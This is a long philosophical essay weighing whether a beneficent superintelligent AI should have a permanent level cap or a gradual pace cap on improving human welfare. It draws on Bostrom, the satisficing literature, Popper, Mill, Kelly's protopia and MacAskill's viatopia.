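The deaths of 170,000 people a day are an argument against a cap that lets those deaths continue, but not much of one against a temporary cap under which people are already healthy and no longer age. This may be the paper's most important result for choosing between caps. The deaths don't support a permanent level cap either. If removing the cap would double the quality of life, people with 1,400 years ahead of them who kept it forever would lose half of what they could have had. They would do better to remove it at any risk below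 50 percent.

A limited AI may not be able to deliver so much, because ending ageing might take the same abilities that make a superintelligence dangerous. Systems slightly less capable than a superintelligence could also make the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons, and in Bostrom's model higher mortality shortens the best pause.

A forum reader complained that the paper never estimates how likely a breakthrough against ageing is without superintelligence, although Bostrom admits that such a breakthrough could change the best date considerably. Bostrom replied to another reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to let people wait longer. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up that progress, and counted this as one more reason to pause late. He also wrote that if people could somehow become safe individually and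 collectively, concern for those now alive would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

### What people want besides more years

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI, and is shocked that someone known for his concern about the far future would leave future generations out. Bostrom openly says that he omits them and leaves the wider analysis for later. Häggström thinks this isn't good enough, because policymakers may act on the paper before the later work exists.

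Häggström also doubts that the model describes what living people want. He expects that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of being killed in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and would think it bizarre to be asked. He considers it an unattractive kind of paternalism to overrule them on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a related objection on the forum, that a count of life-years leaves out other wishes of people alive now. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, added that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on immortality. This is slightly too strong, because the go/no-go rule forbids a gamble with less than about a 3 percent chance of success, though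 it would have allowed them to stake all their descendants on a 4 percent chance.

Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the narrow view all things considered. He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament", which gives some weight to each of several moral theories, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future generations, so concern for existing people is not an unusual starting point.

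That defends the decision to write the paper, but anyone deciding on a real cap still needs to know how much the omission matters. One forum reader recalculated the best waits for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the best wait grows from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's simplest table grows by at least four years. Even a modest concern for future generations therefore removes much of the case for haste.

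Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, found a similar difference between individuals and humanity. He was surprised how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to take a risk of a few percent, and worried that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept even more risk.

Another forum reader pointed out that the go/no-go rule treats two different offers as equal. In one, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. In the other, 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for 1,400 years. Most of us would find the second offer monstrous, and anyone who wants humanity to survive should think the first is even worse. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery might be wrong in a way that allowing a technology is not, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with terribly unequal lives. Both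 points are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the go/no-go rule ignores.

The remaining dispute is about who should decide. Häggström thinks it would be reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. When Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison leaves the choice to a social planner, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks. A cap raises the same problem, because whoever imposes it also decides for people who may be dying of something the AI could cure. Still, we usually demand stronger consent for exposing someone to a new danger than for leaving an old one in place.

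### How soon the benefits could arrive

All these calculations depend on what the AI can do for people. In 2024, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Häggström, its central idea is that AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. The decade would begin once there was something like "a country of geniuses in a data center", which Amodei thought might exist by late 2026 or a few years later.

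Even on the earliest of those dates, the decade has barely begun, so the death rates of 2026 cannot refute the forecast, and they don't yet support it. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that technical progress in longevity medicine had so far been slow. He also expects a lag between discovery and benefit, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. A 20-year lag would lower the limit in the go/no-go rule only from 97 to about 95 percent. It would matter much more to the people who die during those 20 years, who have the strongest reason to want an early launch.

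Golden Rice shows how hard it can be to measure the harm done by caution. Scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman (2014) estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because approval was delayed. Their estimate depends on the assumption that the rice had been available since the early 2000s.

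Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover disputed this kind of account in *Disembedding grain* (2016), a study centred on the Philippines. They argued that the rice was still not ready for farmers because breeders had struggled to produce varieties that grew well enough, and that opponents were not the main cause of the delay. If they are right, many of those life-years were lost because the rice was hard to breed, and faster approval would not have saved them.

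## The case that good enough is enough

The huge losses that critics attribute to a cap count against it only if a benefactor ought to provide a much better outcome whenever there is no reason not to. Some philosophers hold instead that someone who has done enough for others may stop, even if doing more would take nothing from them and endanger nobody. If they are right, a designer could concede that a level cap has an enormous opportunity cost and still do nothing wrong by installing it.

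### A free cabin and a dying wish

The best-known defence of this view is Michael Slote's *Satisficing Consequentialism* (1984). In one of his cases, a hotel manager lets a stranded family stay for free in a cabin that is good enough for them, though not the best one available. In another, a dying warrior can make one wish for the family he leaves behind. He wishes for them to be comfortably off, knowing he could have wished for something better. Slote thinks neither acts wrongly.

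Slote removes the usual excuses from these cases. The better choice requires no real sacrifice from the giver, and the warrior does not fear that wealth would corrupt his family. Like the capped AI, the manager and the warrior could do better for other people but settle for doing well enough.

Many people will agree with Slote about the cabin and the wish, but their reaction may depend on facts he has asked them to ignore. They may be thinking that money can drive families apart, and that a finer cabin matters little by the next morning. In a case closer to the AI's, the warrior would choose between comfort for his family and lives for them that are seven times as good, free of disease and centuries long. If he chose comfort, his children might reasonably ask him to justify it.

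Nobody in Slote's cases asks for more, either. If the family asked for a better cabin that was standing empty, and the manager refused because the one they had was good enough, she would seem mean, or perhaps worse. A lasting level cap is a refusal of this kind, because some of the people under it will probably ask for more.

### Whether having enough is a reason to stop

Philip Pettit replied to Slote, also in 1984, that satisficing makes sense only when there is some further reason for it. If you think one outcome is better than another, you already have a reason to choose it. Saying that the other is good enough doesn't explain why you turned the better one down, because the better one is good enough too. A further reason might be that the better option would take too long to find, but Slote's warrior only has to wish for it.

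On Tucker's reading in *How to Think About Satisficing*, Slote later held that we always have some reason to choose the best, but that not needing any more can count against it. The AI's designers could say the same about people who are already healthy and secure. But something nobody needs, such as most music, can still be well worth having. It is also unclear whether a healthy person of 70 "needs" another thousand years.

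Tucker doesn't count this as satisficing. On his definition, a satisficer wants a certain amount of some good purely for its own sake, and takes a lesser option because it provides that amount. He uses the term "motivated submaximization" for cases where someone wants as much of the good as possible but accepts less because of something else they care about, such as not violating anyone's rights. He thinks that most supposed defences of satisficing, including Slote's, defend motivated submaximization instead.

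Tucker nevertheless defends satisficing against objections like Pettit's. These objections assume that a better option always gives us some reason to choose it, and that we may not ignore this reason unless something opposes it. He accepts the first assumption but questions the second. Some reasons *require* us to choose a certain way unless there are reasons against it. If an operation would be very painful, for example, it is a mistake to have it without a reason such as saving your life. Other reasons might only *justify* a choice. The pleasure of a snack makes it sensible to eat the snack, but doesn't make it a mistake to go without. Tucker suggests that the prospect of a better life might require us to act until we are well off, and only justify acting after that.

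Some critics find it hard to imagine a reason that justifies an act without requiring it. Tucker complains that they have hardly argued against the idea, but he doesn't claim to have proved that such reasons exist. He calls the result a kind of stalemate, with no good argument yet for or against satisficing.

Even if Tucker's suggestion is correct, it gives little support for a cap. It would allow designers to choose a capped AI over an equally cheap and safe uncapped one, but they would have no reason to do so. His threshold also depends on whether the person choosing is well off. You may pass up a snack because the loss is yours, but it takes further argument to show that a benefactor may pass up improvements on behalf of billions of other people.

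Tucker is more successful against the charge that satisficing is incoherent. Someone whose ultimate aim is to have at least 9 million units of well-being doesn't frustrate that aim by turning down 9 million and one. A capped AI could be coherent in the same way, though its designers might still be wrong to give it that aim. But a satisficing aim doesn't amount to a level cap, because an AI whose aim is for everyone to be at 70 or above would achieve it just as well by taking them to 500. To set a lasting limit, designers would have to add something that stops the AI from going higher.

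### Happiness, knowledge and achievement

Whether there is a point at which people have enough may depend on the good in question. Hurka argues that an absolute threshold suits happiness much better than it suits knowledge or achievement. If you have had a good lunch and there are free chocolate bars nearby, you would enjoy one, but you do nothing wrong by staying where you are. A bystander has no duty to fetch one for you, but would have a duty to cheer you up if you were miserable. Hurka calls happiness "normatively satiable", meaning that the duty to provide it ends once people are simply happy, even if they could still feel a deeper satisfaction with life as a whole.

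Achievement seems different. A Bach or an Einstein could pass any ordinary threshold with little effort. If only the threshold mattered, they would have no duty to develop their talents further. Hurka finds this unacceptable, because the duty surely applies to the most talented people as much as to anyone else. He adds that popular ideals also favor doing as well as possible over doing reasonably well, as in the Olympic motto "Faster, Higher, Stronger". He admits that he is only judging which principle fits each value better on balance.

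On Hurka's view, an AI that promotes happiness could stop once everyone is happy. The absolute view demands as much help as maximizing does for people who are still below the threshold, so an average happiness of 70 would not justify stopping while some people are miserable. An AI that promotes knowledge and achievement would have no such stopping point. It might owe a promising mathematician better teachers and several more centuries to work. A designer who agreed with Hurka could therefore let the AI stop making people happier, but not let it stop helping them learn and create.

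Hurka's argument does not quite establish this. Bach's duty is to develop his own talents, and Hurka deliberately sets aside what Bach owes to his listeners. An AI that develops other people's talents, by contrast, could defeat its purpose by doing too much. If it proves a theorem for a mathematician, the mathematician has achieved nothing. A cap on the AI alone would also leave Bach free to go on composing. It would hold him back mainly where he needs the AI's help to go further, for instance if he would otherwise die before he finishes.

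Some people apply thresholds to goods of this kind. Hurka mentions Martha Nussbaum, who attributes to Aristotle the view that a society should focus on bringing more citizens up to a threshold of capability rather than on helping those already above it. Hurka replies that Aristotle thought more of an intrinsic good was always better. The threshold rule is sensible for a government with a limited budget, but an AI that can help everyone at no cost doesn't have to choose between people below the threshold and those above it.

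### Failing to help and blocking help

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism* (2006), Ben Bradley objects that a threshold permits people to make things worse on purpose. Suppose that an outcome worth 20 is good enough. If you stay on the couch, the outcome will be worth 100, but you could get up and replace it with one worth 20. The threshold permits this, even though it takes effort and destroys four-fifths of the value.

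Comparative thresholds have a similar problem. Slater describes a case by Tim Mulgan in which a trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting a bystander named Bob so that he falls in front of it. Shooting Bob saves ten people and kills one, so it does about 90 percent as much good as using the sandbag, and a theory that counts 90 percent as good enough permits it.

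A designer who installs a cap may resemble someone who fails to help or the person who gets off the couch, depending on what would have happened without the cap. A team that sets out to build a modest medical AI and never builds anything more powerful has only failed to do more. But if a team has a finished AI that is about to raise everyone to 500 and writes extra code to stop it at 70, the case looks much more like Bradley's example, because the team does additional work and people end up with less.

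*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers, 2010) draws a related distinction between *preventing* a good and only *precluding* it. Someone who picks the less enjoyable of two films only precludes the pleasure of the better one, since that pleasure was not already on its way. By this test, the first team precludes a better world and the second prevents one. Rogers doubts that the distinction makes a serious difference to his argument, and a strict consequentialist would say that people lose just as much either way.

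The second team could say that it is only withdrawing its own help, like someone who writes a cheque to a charity and tears it up before posting it, which hardly robs anyone. A case in Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* suggests that this is still harder to excuse than not helping in the first place. You set up a large donation to charity while sleepwalking, and wake to find that the payment is about to go out. Chappell thinks that asking you to leave the payment alone would be less demanding than asking you to make the same donation from scratch. Similarly, asking designers to leave a working beneficent AI alone is less demanding than asking them to build one. A cap that they add late therefore needs a better justification than a modest design that they choose at the start. It needs a better one still if it also stops other people from building an uncapped AI, because it then blocks help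 that was not the team's to withdraw.

### Excuses that depend on the helper's burden

Some defenders of satisficing avoid such verdicts by excusing people only when achieving a better result would be too demanding. John Turri did this in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily* (2005), a reply to Mulgan, and Rogers developed the approach further in answer to Bradley. Rogers proposes that an act that falls short of the best can still be right if it leaves things good enough and no worse than before, provided that every better alternative would either require a very large sacrifice from the agent, relative to the gain, or not be appreciably better.

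A cap at 70 leaves people comfortable and better off than they were at 50, so it meets the first two conditions. It fails the last one, because going to 500 is an enormous improvement and requires no sacrifice from the AI. Rogers would accept this result, since he doesn't think it is too demanding to require an appreciably better outcome when it takes no significant sacrifice. He excuses a man called Trent for staying on a bench instead of getting a candy bar, but only because the walk takes real effort compared with such a small pleasure.

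*Accommodating Options* also objects that Rogers's principle doesn't explain where the threshold comes from. The designers of a level cap would likewise have to explain why people have enough at 70, rather than at 60 or 200.

Chappell's effort-based view sets no threshold for outcomes, and under it an AI that finds the better option effortless has no excuse for not choosing it. By effort he means willpower, and he thinks we can be required to exert as much of it as a decently concerned person would be willing to. In an example close to the AI's case, Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, so he could easily bring himself to save five strangers instead of his best friend. If saving the five really is best, Chappell thinks Adam must do it, even though he will be devastated when the pill wears off. Chappell's excuses are meant for ordinary human weakness, which Adam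 temporarily lacks and the AI may never have.

Chappell also separates what we may do without deserving blame from what we have most reason to do. He thinks we always have most reason to do what is best, so even a designer he would not blame for installing a cap would have had more reason to leave it out.

Weber (2025), in *When Enough Is Not Enough*, replaces fixed limits with a ratio. To compare an act *a* with a less burdensome act *b*, Weber divides the extra good by the extra burden:

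(goodness of *a* − goodness of *b*) / (burden of *a* − burden of *b*)

If the ratio is high enough, you must choose *a*. You don't have to go out in bad weather to give your neighbour a spare bouquet that would please them a little. But if you are stuck on a railway line and can only save yourself by blowing up a crowded train, you must let the train kill you.

This formula is useful for judging the designers, who have burdens even if the AI has none. Suppose they would lose a million units of welfare through the extra work of making an uncapped AI as safe as a capped one. If the AI then raised eight billion people from 70 to 500 for a single year, it would produce more than three million units for every unit the designers lost. It is hard to think of a required ratio high enough to excuse them for capping it. Where the burdens are equal, the formula would divide by zero, so Weber requires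 the better outcome.

The table applies these views to an AI that could take everyone from 50 to 500 without cost or risk.

| View | Lowest level at which the AI may stop |
|---|---|
| Maximizing | 500 |
| Absolute threshold of 70 | 70 |
| Comparative threshold: two-thirds of the possible improvement | 350 |
| Comparative threshold: 90 percent of the best outcome | 450 |
| Rogers, with a threshold of 70 | Just below 500, where the difference is no longer appreciable |
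| Chappell | 500 |
| Weber | 500 |

Only the absolute threshold permits a stop at 70, and it is the view that Bradley's couch example makes so hard to accept.

These repairs may be too strict about generous people, however. Weber discusses Slater's objection about a donor who gives away all their savings, far more than duty requires, but chooses a slightly less effective charity because it researches an illness their mother hoped to eradicate. Condemning this donor seems wrong, and perhaps we should be just as slow to condemn an AI that ends disease and poverty and then stops. But the donor's choice does only a little less good than the best one, and the donor has a personal reason for it. Weber compares this with someone who saves two people from a burning building and leaves a third behind because they don't much like him, which hardly anyone would excuse.

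Weber also allows that a threshold might describe what each person can claim as a matter of justice. This could explain why Slote's hotel guests seem to have no complaint. If that view is right, people at 70 might have no claim to anything better, but it would not follow that the AI does well to withhold it.

### When no option is best

If there is no best option, any choice stops short of a better one. Tucker describes a genie that will give you a life with any level of well-being you choose. If there is no highest level, there is no best wish, because you could always have named a higher one. The philosopher Roy Sorensen concludes that any choice would be irrational. Many others think you may name some very high level.

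An AI with unlimited power would be in the same position, and nobody could blame it merely for providing less than it could have. But this gives little support to a cap at 70, because having to stop somewhere doesn't justify stopping low. A genie's client who asked for 70 when they could have had a billion would need some other reason. A comparative threshold doesn't help either, because there is no best outcome for it to be measured against.

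The problem also arises because the genie grants only one wish. An AI that improves lives as it goes along never has to choose a final level of well-being, and can make each decade better than the last for as long as it is able. The difficulty returns if the AI can always provide more by waiting. If it kept reinvesting its resources, it would never help anyone. It would therefore need a rule about when to start spending them, which would limit how long people wait without capping how well they eventually live.

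A real AI would have a finite amount of matter and energy, so there might be a best way to use them. If value instead approaches a ceiling without reaching it, there is no best option, but stopping very close to the ceiling loses almost nothing.

### Reasons that could support a cap

If having enough is not a reason in itself, defenders of a level cap need to show that going further would sacrifice something else that matters. They would then be doing what Tucker calls submaximizing for a reason, which he thinks is much easier to defend than satisficing. Apart from the lack of a best option, he lists three familiar reasons for submaximizing.

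One possible reason for doing less than the most good is a special connection to particular people. You might be allowed to do what is best for your family even if another choice would do more good overall. This could explain why a benefactor helps some people more than others, but not why it would hold everyone at the same modest level when helping one person takes nothing from another.

A more promising reason is that we may be unable to rank some goods against each other. Suppose the AI can take people to 500 only by making most of their decisions for them, and that there is no common scale for comparing comfort with running one's own life. A designer who gives up some comfort to preserve people's independence has not turned down a better option overall. But this supports limiting only help that reduces people's independence. It would not justify withholding a treatment for arthritis,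 or an extra century of health that left people as independent as before.

Tucker's remaining reason is that the best outcome might violate someone's rights, and people may well have a right to refuse improvements to their own lives. *Accommodating Options* gives the example of someone who could holiday alone in Fiji or Belgium, would enjoy Fiji appreciably more, and chooses Belgium. This may be foolish, but it doesn't seem morally wrong. People who would rather stay at 70 should likewise be free to do so. But the AI can respect their choice by asking before it helps, whereas a cap on everyone would also overrule people who want the improvements.

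Tucker's cases assume that the person choosing knows every option and how good each one is. The designers of a powerful AI would not know this, and the AI could be badly mistaken about what is good for people, so a cap might be a sensible precaution. Designers who install one for this reason are not satisficing in Tucker's sense, because they still want the best for people and expect better results with the cap than without it. They would have no reason to keep the cap once the danger had passed.

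## The case for improving step by step

A designer who worries that an AI may be wrong about what is good for people could choose a pace cap instead of a level cap, with steps small enough for people to notice a mistake before it does much harm. Political philosophers argued for small steps long before AI, when they wrote about governments that wanted to perfect society.

### Learning from small mistakes

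In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper contrasted two ways of reforming a society. The *utopian engineer* draws up a blueprint of the ideal state and rebuilds all of society to match it. The *piecemeal engineer* looks for the worst evils people now suffer and changes one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the schools. Popper had drawn the same contrast in a 1940 lecture, which the tech blogger leontrolski reprinted in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (2022) to criticize people in software who want to tear things down and build perfection.

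Popper prefers small reforms mainly because their errors are easier to detect. If a government changes one tax and shops start to close, it can guess the cause and change the tax back. If it reforms taxes, farms and courts in the same year, nobody can tell which change closed the shops. Popper concedes that mechanical engineers plan whole factories in advance. But they can do so only because they have already made their mistakes on models and older machines, and nobody has comparable experience of rebuilding societies.

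He also thinks that people who plan a whole society anew silence those who could correct them. Rebuilding a society causes years of inconvenience, so the planners have to disregard many complaints, and they suppress reasonable ones along with the unreasonable. Even a benevolent dictator then can't find out whether his measures do any good. The work also takes so long that later rulers may prefer a different ideal, and the steps already taken may lead away from it.

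Popper says that planners cannot have the knowledge they need because they lack experience, but Alexander (2024) points out in *We can work it out* that they could get experience by trying. Alexander thinks the better evidence is that the Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. If its plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area where only 800 people died, the funeral directors still had to make all 1,000.

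An AI might avoid some of these failures. It could listen to billions of complaints at once, and it would not die and leave the plan to a successor with other ideas. But a plan that never changes hands could outlast the ideals of the people it was meant for. Some of the knowledge the AI needs may also not exist yet. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that much of what a planner needs to know is tacit, and perhaps comes into being only when people face a real choice. If so, even a brilliant AI could not work out in advance what people would make of a far better life, and would have to offer them some of it to find out.

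Goldstein and Salib also defend democracy as a way of correcting errors. Voters only have to notice that things are going badly and remove the government, even if they don't know which policy is best. An AI under a pace cap would need some equivalent of losing an election, because small steps give little protection if nobody can stop the next one.

Popper's distinction between piecemeal and utopian social engineering can be hard to apply. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first counted the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, although they now look clearly utopian. Designers could make the same mistake about an AI whose individual changes seem modest but add up to a total plan.

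Popper also wanted his method used only to reduce suffering, a limit that a supporter of unlimited improvement would reject. He held that suffering makes a direct moral appeal for help, whereas there is no similar call to increase the happiness of someone who is doing well anyway. An AI that adopted both his method and this aim would remove evils one by one and then stop, which is a level cap. However, his argument about learning from mistakes doesn't depend on the aim. It applies just as well to an AI that goes on to improve healthy people's lives, and perhaps better, since people know less about how to do that than about how to relieve suffering.

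### Trying out different lives

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave another reason for leaving room to experiment. He argued that people should be free to try different ways of living as long as they don't harm others, because nobody is infallible about what is good and a way of life that helps one person flourish may stifle another. The worth of a new way of life becomes clear only when somebody tries it, and others can then copy or avoid it. Mill also thought that people develop their judgement by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them.

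Mill took much of this from the Prussian scholar Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote *The Limits of State Action* in the 1790s. Humboldt held that people need both freedom and a variety of situations to develop. He concluded that the state should protect its citizens from violence and foreign enemies but should not try to promote their positive welfare, because its help would make them more alike and less energetic. A beneficent AI could help far more effectively than the Prussian state, so it might do more of the damage Humboldt feared.

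These arguments support variety more clearly than slowness. An AI could quickly create a thousand very different communities and let everyone move between them, which would provide many of the experiments Mill wanted. But even a clever experimenter can't speed up some experiments. Finding out what a 300-year marriage is like takes 300 years. If the AI moved everyone to a new kind of life before the first volunteers had lived it for long, there would be nobody left in the old kind to compare them with.

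Humboldt's conclusion also goes further than his reasons require. An AI that cures arthritis does not make people more alike in any way that matters, and probably lets them try more things. His worry applies better to an AI that chooses people's work, friends and beliefs for them.

### Kelly's protopia

Kevin Kelly, who helped launch the magazine *Wired*, coined the word "protopia" in 2011. He describes it as a future slightly better than the present, perhaps by 1 or 2 percent a year, and as a direction people move in without ever arriving. He thinks utopia is impossible and would not want it anyway. People keep changing their minds about what matters most, so a world built around one set of values would confine some of them.

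Kelly's *Slouching towards Protopia* describes protopia as having as many new problems as new benefits. Ships bring shipwrecks, and cheap food brings obesity. If inventions only replaced old problems with new ones, people would be no better off. Kelly (2014), in *The Technium*, uses a stone hammer to explain why there is still a small net gain. Its owner can use it to kill someone or to build something, and these uses might cancel out. But nobody had that choice before the hammer existed, and Kelly counts the choice itself as a good, which tips the balance very slightly toward benefit.

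Kelly's argument that technology does good by adding choices is more convincing for hammers than for weapons that could kill millions. An extra choice usually benefits the person who has it but can be terrible for everyone else. If a new machine allowed anyone to start a pandemic, few people would welcome it. Kelly has better evidence in the last 300 years, when people became healthier, safer and more literate, and hundreds of millions left their farms for cities that offered more kinds of work. But he also expects AI to cause the greatest problems people have ever had, so past gains are an uncertain guide to what it will do.

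Kelly describes how fast progress tends to go but doesn't recommend capping its pace. In *The Technium* he argues that bans only postpone a technology and that people learn to steer it by using it. He told Big Think that the answer to the problems of AI is better AI. In the same interview, though, he describes how the Amish decide collectively which devices to accept by asking whether each one will hold their communities together. They have been slow to adopt mobile phones but are now doing so because the phones connect distant settlements. Designers could imitate this by having an AI offer each improvement first to a few communities that want it, while the rest watch.

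Errors are harder to notice with Kelly's small steps than with Popper's. Kelly says that a gain of 1 or 2 percent is invisible except in retrospect. A loss of 1 percent a year would be just as hard to see, and after 20 years it would have reduced welfare by 18 percent. Popper's reforms are small because each affects one institution, but the effect there may be large, so people notice when a reform fails. Errors would therefore be easier to catch if an AI changed a lot in one town than if it changed everyone's life imperceptibly.

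### What 1 percent a year adds up to

If welfare grows by 1 percent a year, it multiplies by about 2.7 in a century (1.01¹⁰⁰). At 2 percent, it multiplies by about 7.2. Limiting how fast welfare improves therefore does not limit how high it can eventually rise, even if the rate is so slow that nobody would notice the change from one year to the next.

The table applies steady growth to the earlier example of a climb from 50 to 500, again assuming that the slow path is safe.

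| Yearly gain | Welfare after 100 years | Years to reach 500 | Loss over 1,000 years | Better than the leap if the risk of ruin exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 82 | 462 | about 140,600 units | 28% |
| 1% | 135 | 231 | about 70,500 units | 14% |
| 2% | 362 | 116 | about 35,400 units | 7% |

In the original example, capping the pace at 10 points a year lost only about 10,100 units, but that pace meant a 20 percent improvement in the first year, which is not modest. Kelly's rates lose much more, though still far less than a permanent cap at 70.

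Most of that cost falls on the first generations. If welfare rises 1 percent a year, someone with 40 years left to live would average a welfare of about 61 over those years. Under a level cap that raised everyone to 70 at once, the same person would average 70. Welfare under the pace cap does not reach 70 until year 34, and total welfare since the start takes 64 years to catch up. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive now might therefore prefer the level cap, even though it is much worse in the long run.

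A designer could combine the two approaches. If the AI brought everyone to 70 immediately by ending disease and poverty, and then improved their lives by 1 percent a year, the loss would fall to about 55,600 units. Popper might accept the order of these steps because it deals with the worst evils first, but the initial jump would be too big for his method unless the AI tested each part in one place before using it everywhere.

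Kelly sometimes states the condition for progress differently, as creating 1 percent more than we destroy each year, which is a much lower standard. If people destroy a tenth of everything they value each year and create 1 percent more than they destroyed, the total grows by only 0.1 percent a year, or about 10 percent in a century.

He also warns that protopia works only if nothing interrupts the compounding. One catastrophe per century that destroyed 63 percent of welfare would cancel all the gains from 1 percent annual growth, and extinction would end them permanently. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that people can't manage existential risks by trial and error, their usual way of handling danger, because they couldn't recover from the first error.

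### Large problems that arrive together

In *Viatopia*, a January 2026 Forethought essay, William MacAskill objects that solving problems one at a time gives too little guidance for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will appear at once and people will have to decide which to deal with first. For example, they could speed AI up to cure diseases and create abundance sooner, or slow it down and invest in wisdom, security and cooperation. MacAskill fears that a protopian might take the quick gains at the expense of humanity's long-term prospects.

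Popper's rule to fight the most urgent evil first doesn't settle whether to hurry or delay, because the 170,000 deaths a day and the danger that a hasty launch kills everyone are both urgent. A piecemeal reformer can care about both, and Kelly explicitly wants people to track asteroids and monitor nuclear weapons. But to rank them, the reformer has to decide how likely the catastrophe is and how much the future matters, which can't be determined from a list of present complaints.

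A worldwide cap on the pace of AI is itself a decision that nobody can try out on a small scale first. If one town adopted the cap, it would still get whatever the fastest AI elsewhere produced.

Alexander makes a similar complaint about Popper, who writes as though the only alternative to piecemeal reform were to rebuild everything. Solving one problem can make another better or worse, and it is rational to consider such problems together. Alexander's examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government after the Second World War. Roosevelt and Attlee both changed a lot at once and had a vision of the society they wanted, but neither tried to plan every detail. An AI that halted ageing would also need to think about pensions, housing and how many children people have, even if it introduced the treatment slowly.

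This seriously weakens Popper's rule about changing one institution at a time. It weakens his broader advice less, because Roosevelt and Attlee had to face voters and their successors could repeal what they had done.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

MacAskill doesn't want to return to utopian plans, because people in every generation have felt sure they knew what a perfect society would look like, and their descendants found most of these societies appalling. He proposes that people instead aim for viatopia, an intermediate state that they can recognize without knowing what the best final state would be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still tell that a good education will help.

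MacAskill describes what such a state would contain by adapting John Rawls's idea of *primary goods*, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's *societal primary goods* would help a society whatever future its members were aiming for. His list, which he calls provisional, includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. It also includes conditions that would help a society choose its direction. The society should keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, help better arguments win, make decisions that let people realize what they value, and be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

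*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, the version he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a more exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. If the best feasible level in the running example is 500, a society permanently capped at 70 has 14 percent of that value and is not a viatopia. A society temporarily capped at 70 could be one if it had at least a 42 percent chance of eventually reaching 500 and would otherwise stay at 70. Two societies could therefore be equally comfortable today even though only one of them is a viatopia.

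On the forum, David Mathers asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The example of the lost walkers partly answers him, because it is easier to agree that peace and knowledge are useful than to agree on what they are for. Wei Dai raised an objection that is harder to answer. People disagree about which arguments are better, so they will also disagree about whether a society is helping the better ones to win. Another reader, Simon, pointed out that protopians want most of the same primary goods and asked when the two views would recommend different actions.

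A step-by-step reformer and a viatopian might disagree if an AI offered to take over all political decisions and promised better laws from the first day. A reformer who cared only about fixing bad laws would accept, while a viatopian would worry that people could no longer change course. Kelly would probably refuse, since he wants to expand people's options, so his protopia is closer to viatopia than MacAskill's contrast suggests.

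The longest-discussed proposal for a viatopia is the *long reflection*, which MacAskill and Ord put forward earlier. In this period, humanity would be safe from catastrophe and would work out what kind of society is best before doing anything irreversible. Ord places it after a phase in which people make themselves safe and before one in which they fulfil their potential. He would delay steps such as genetically improving human biology until people were confident about the broad shape of what they wanted. For a beneficent AI, this would amount to a temporary cap on the most radical improvements.

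Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries, and MacAskill once spoke of perhaps a million years. MacAskill now thinks it might take little calendar time, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking, and he says viatopia need not last long. In a February 2026 interview with Wiblin, he compared it to the convention that wrote the US Constitution. In his view, the convention fixed a process of deliberation that left room for experiments, rather than a particular outcome.

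### Whether the world could stop to think

The economist Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, doubts that anyone could hold back irreversible change for centuries. Such change can come from dramatic decisions like settling space, but also from many small local choices that influence one another and within a few decades add up to changes people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. To prevent this, somebody would have to control far more of ordinary life than is necessary to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson thinks this could fairly be called world government.

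Hanson also worries in the Overcoming Bias post that the long reflection might never end. People would grow used to a static world and come to see it as right. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal to do so. A temporary cap on an AI faces the same danger if lifting it requires nearly everyone to agree. Ord would prefer the fewest binding rules that keep one or two countries from endangering everyone, but Hanson replies that such rules would not stop ordinary change from becoming irreversible.

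Goldstein and Salib point out that at 3 percent annual growth, the world economy would be more than 360 times as large after 200 years, so a society that wanted to reflect for 200 years before any great change would have to block even modest growth. They also consider other readings of the proposal. Free societies may already have been reflecting for centuries, in which case it is unclear what is new. Or an AI could do millions of years of thinking in an hour, but people would then have to decide whether to obey its conclusions or treat them as one more opinion, which they might well reject.

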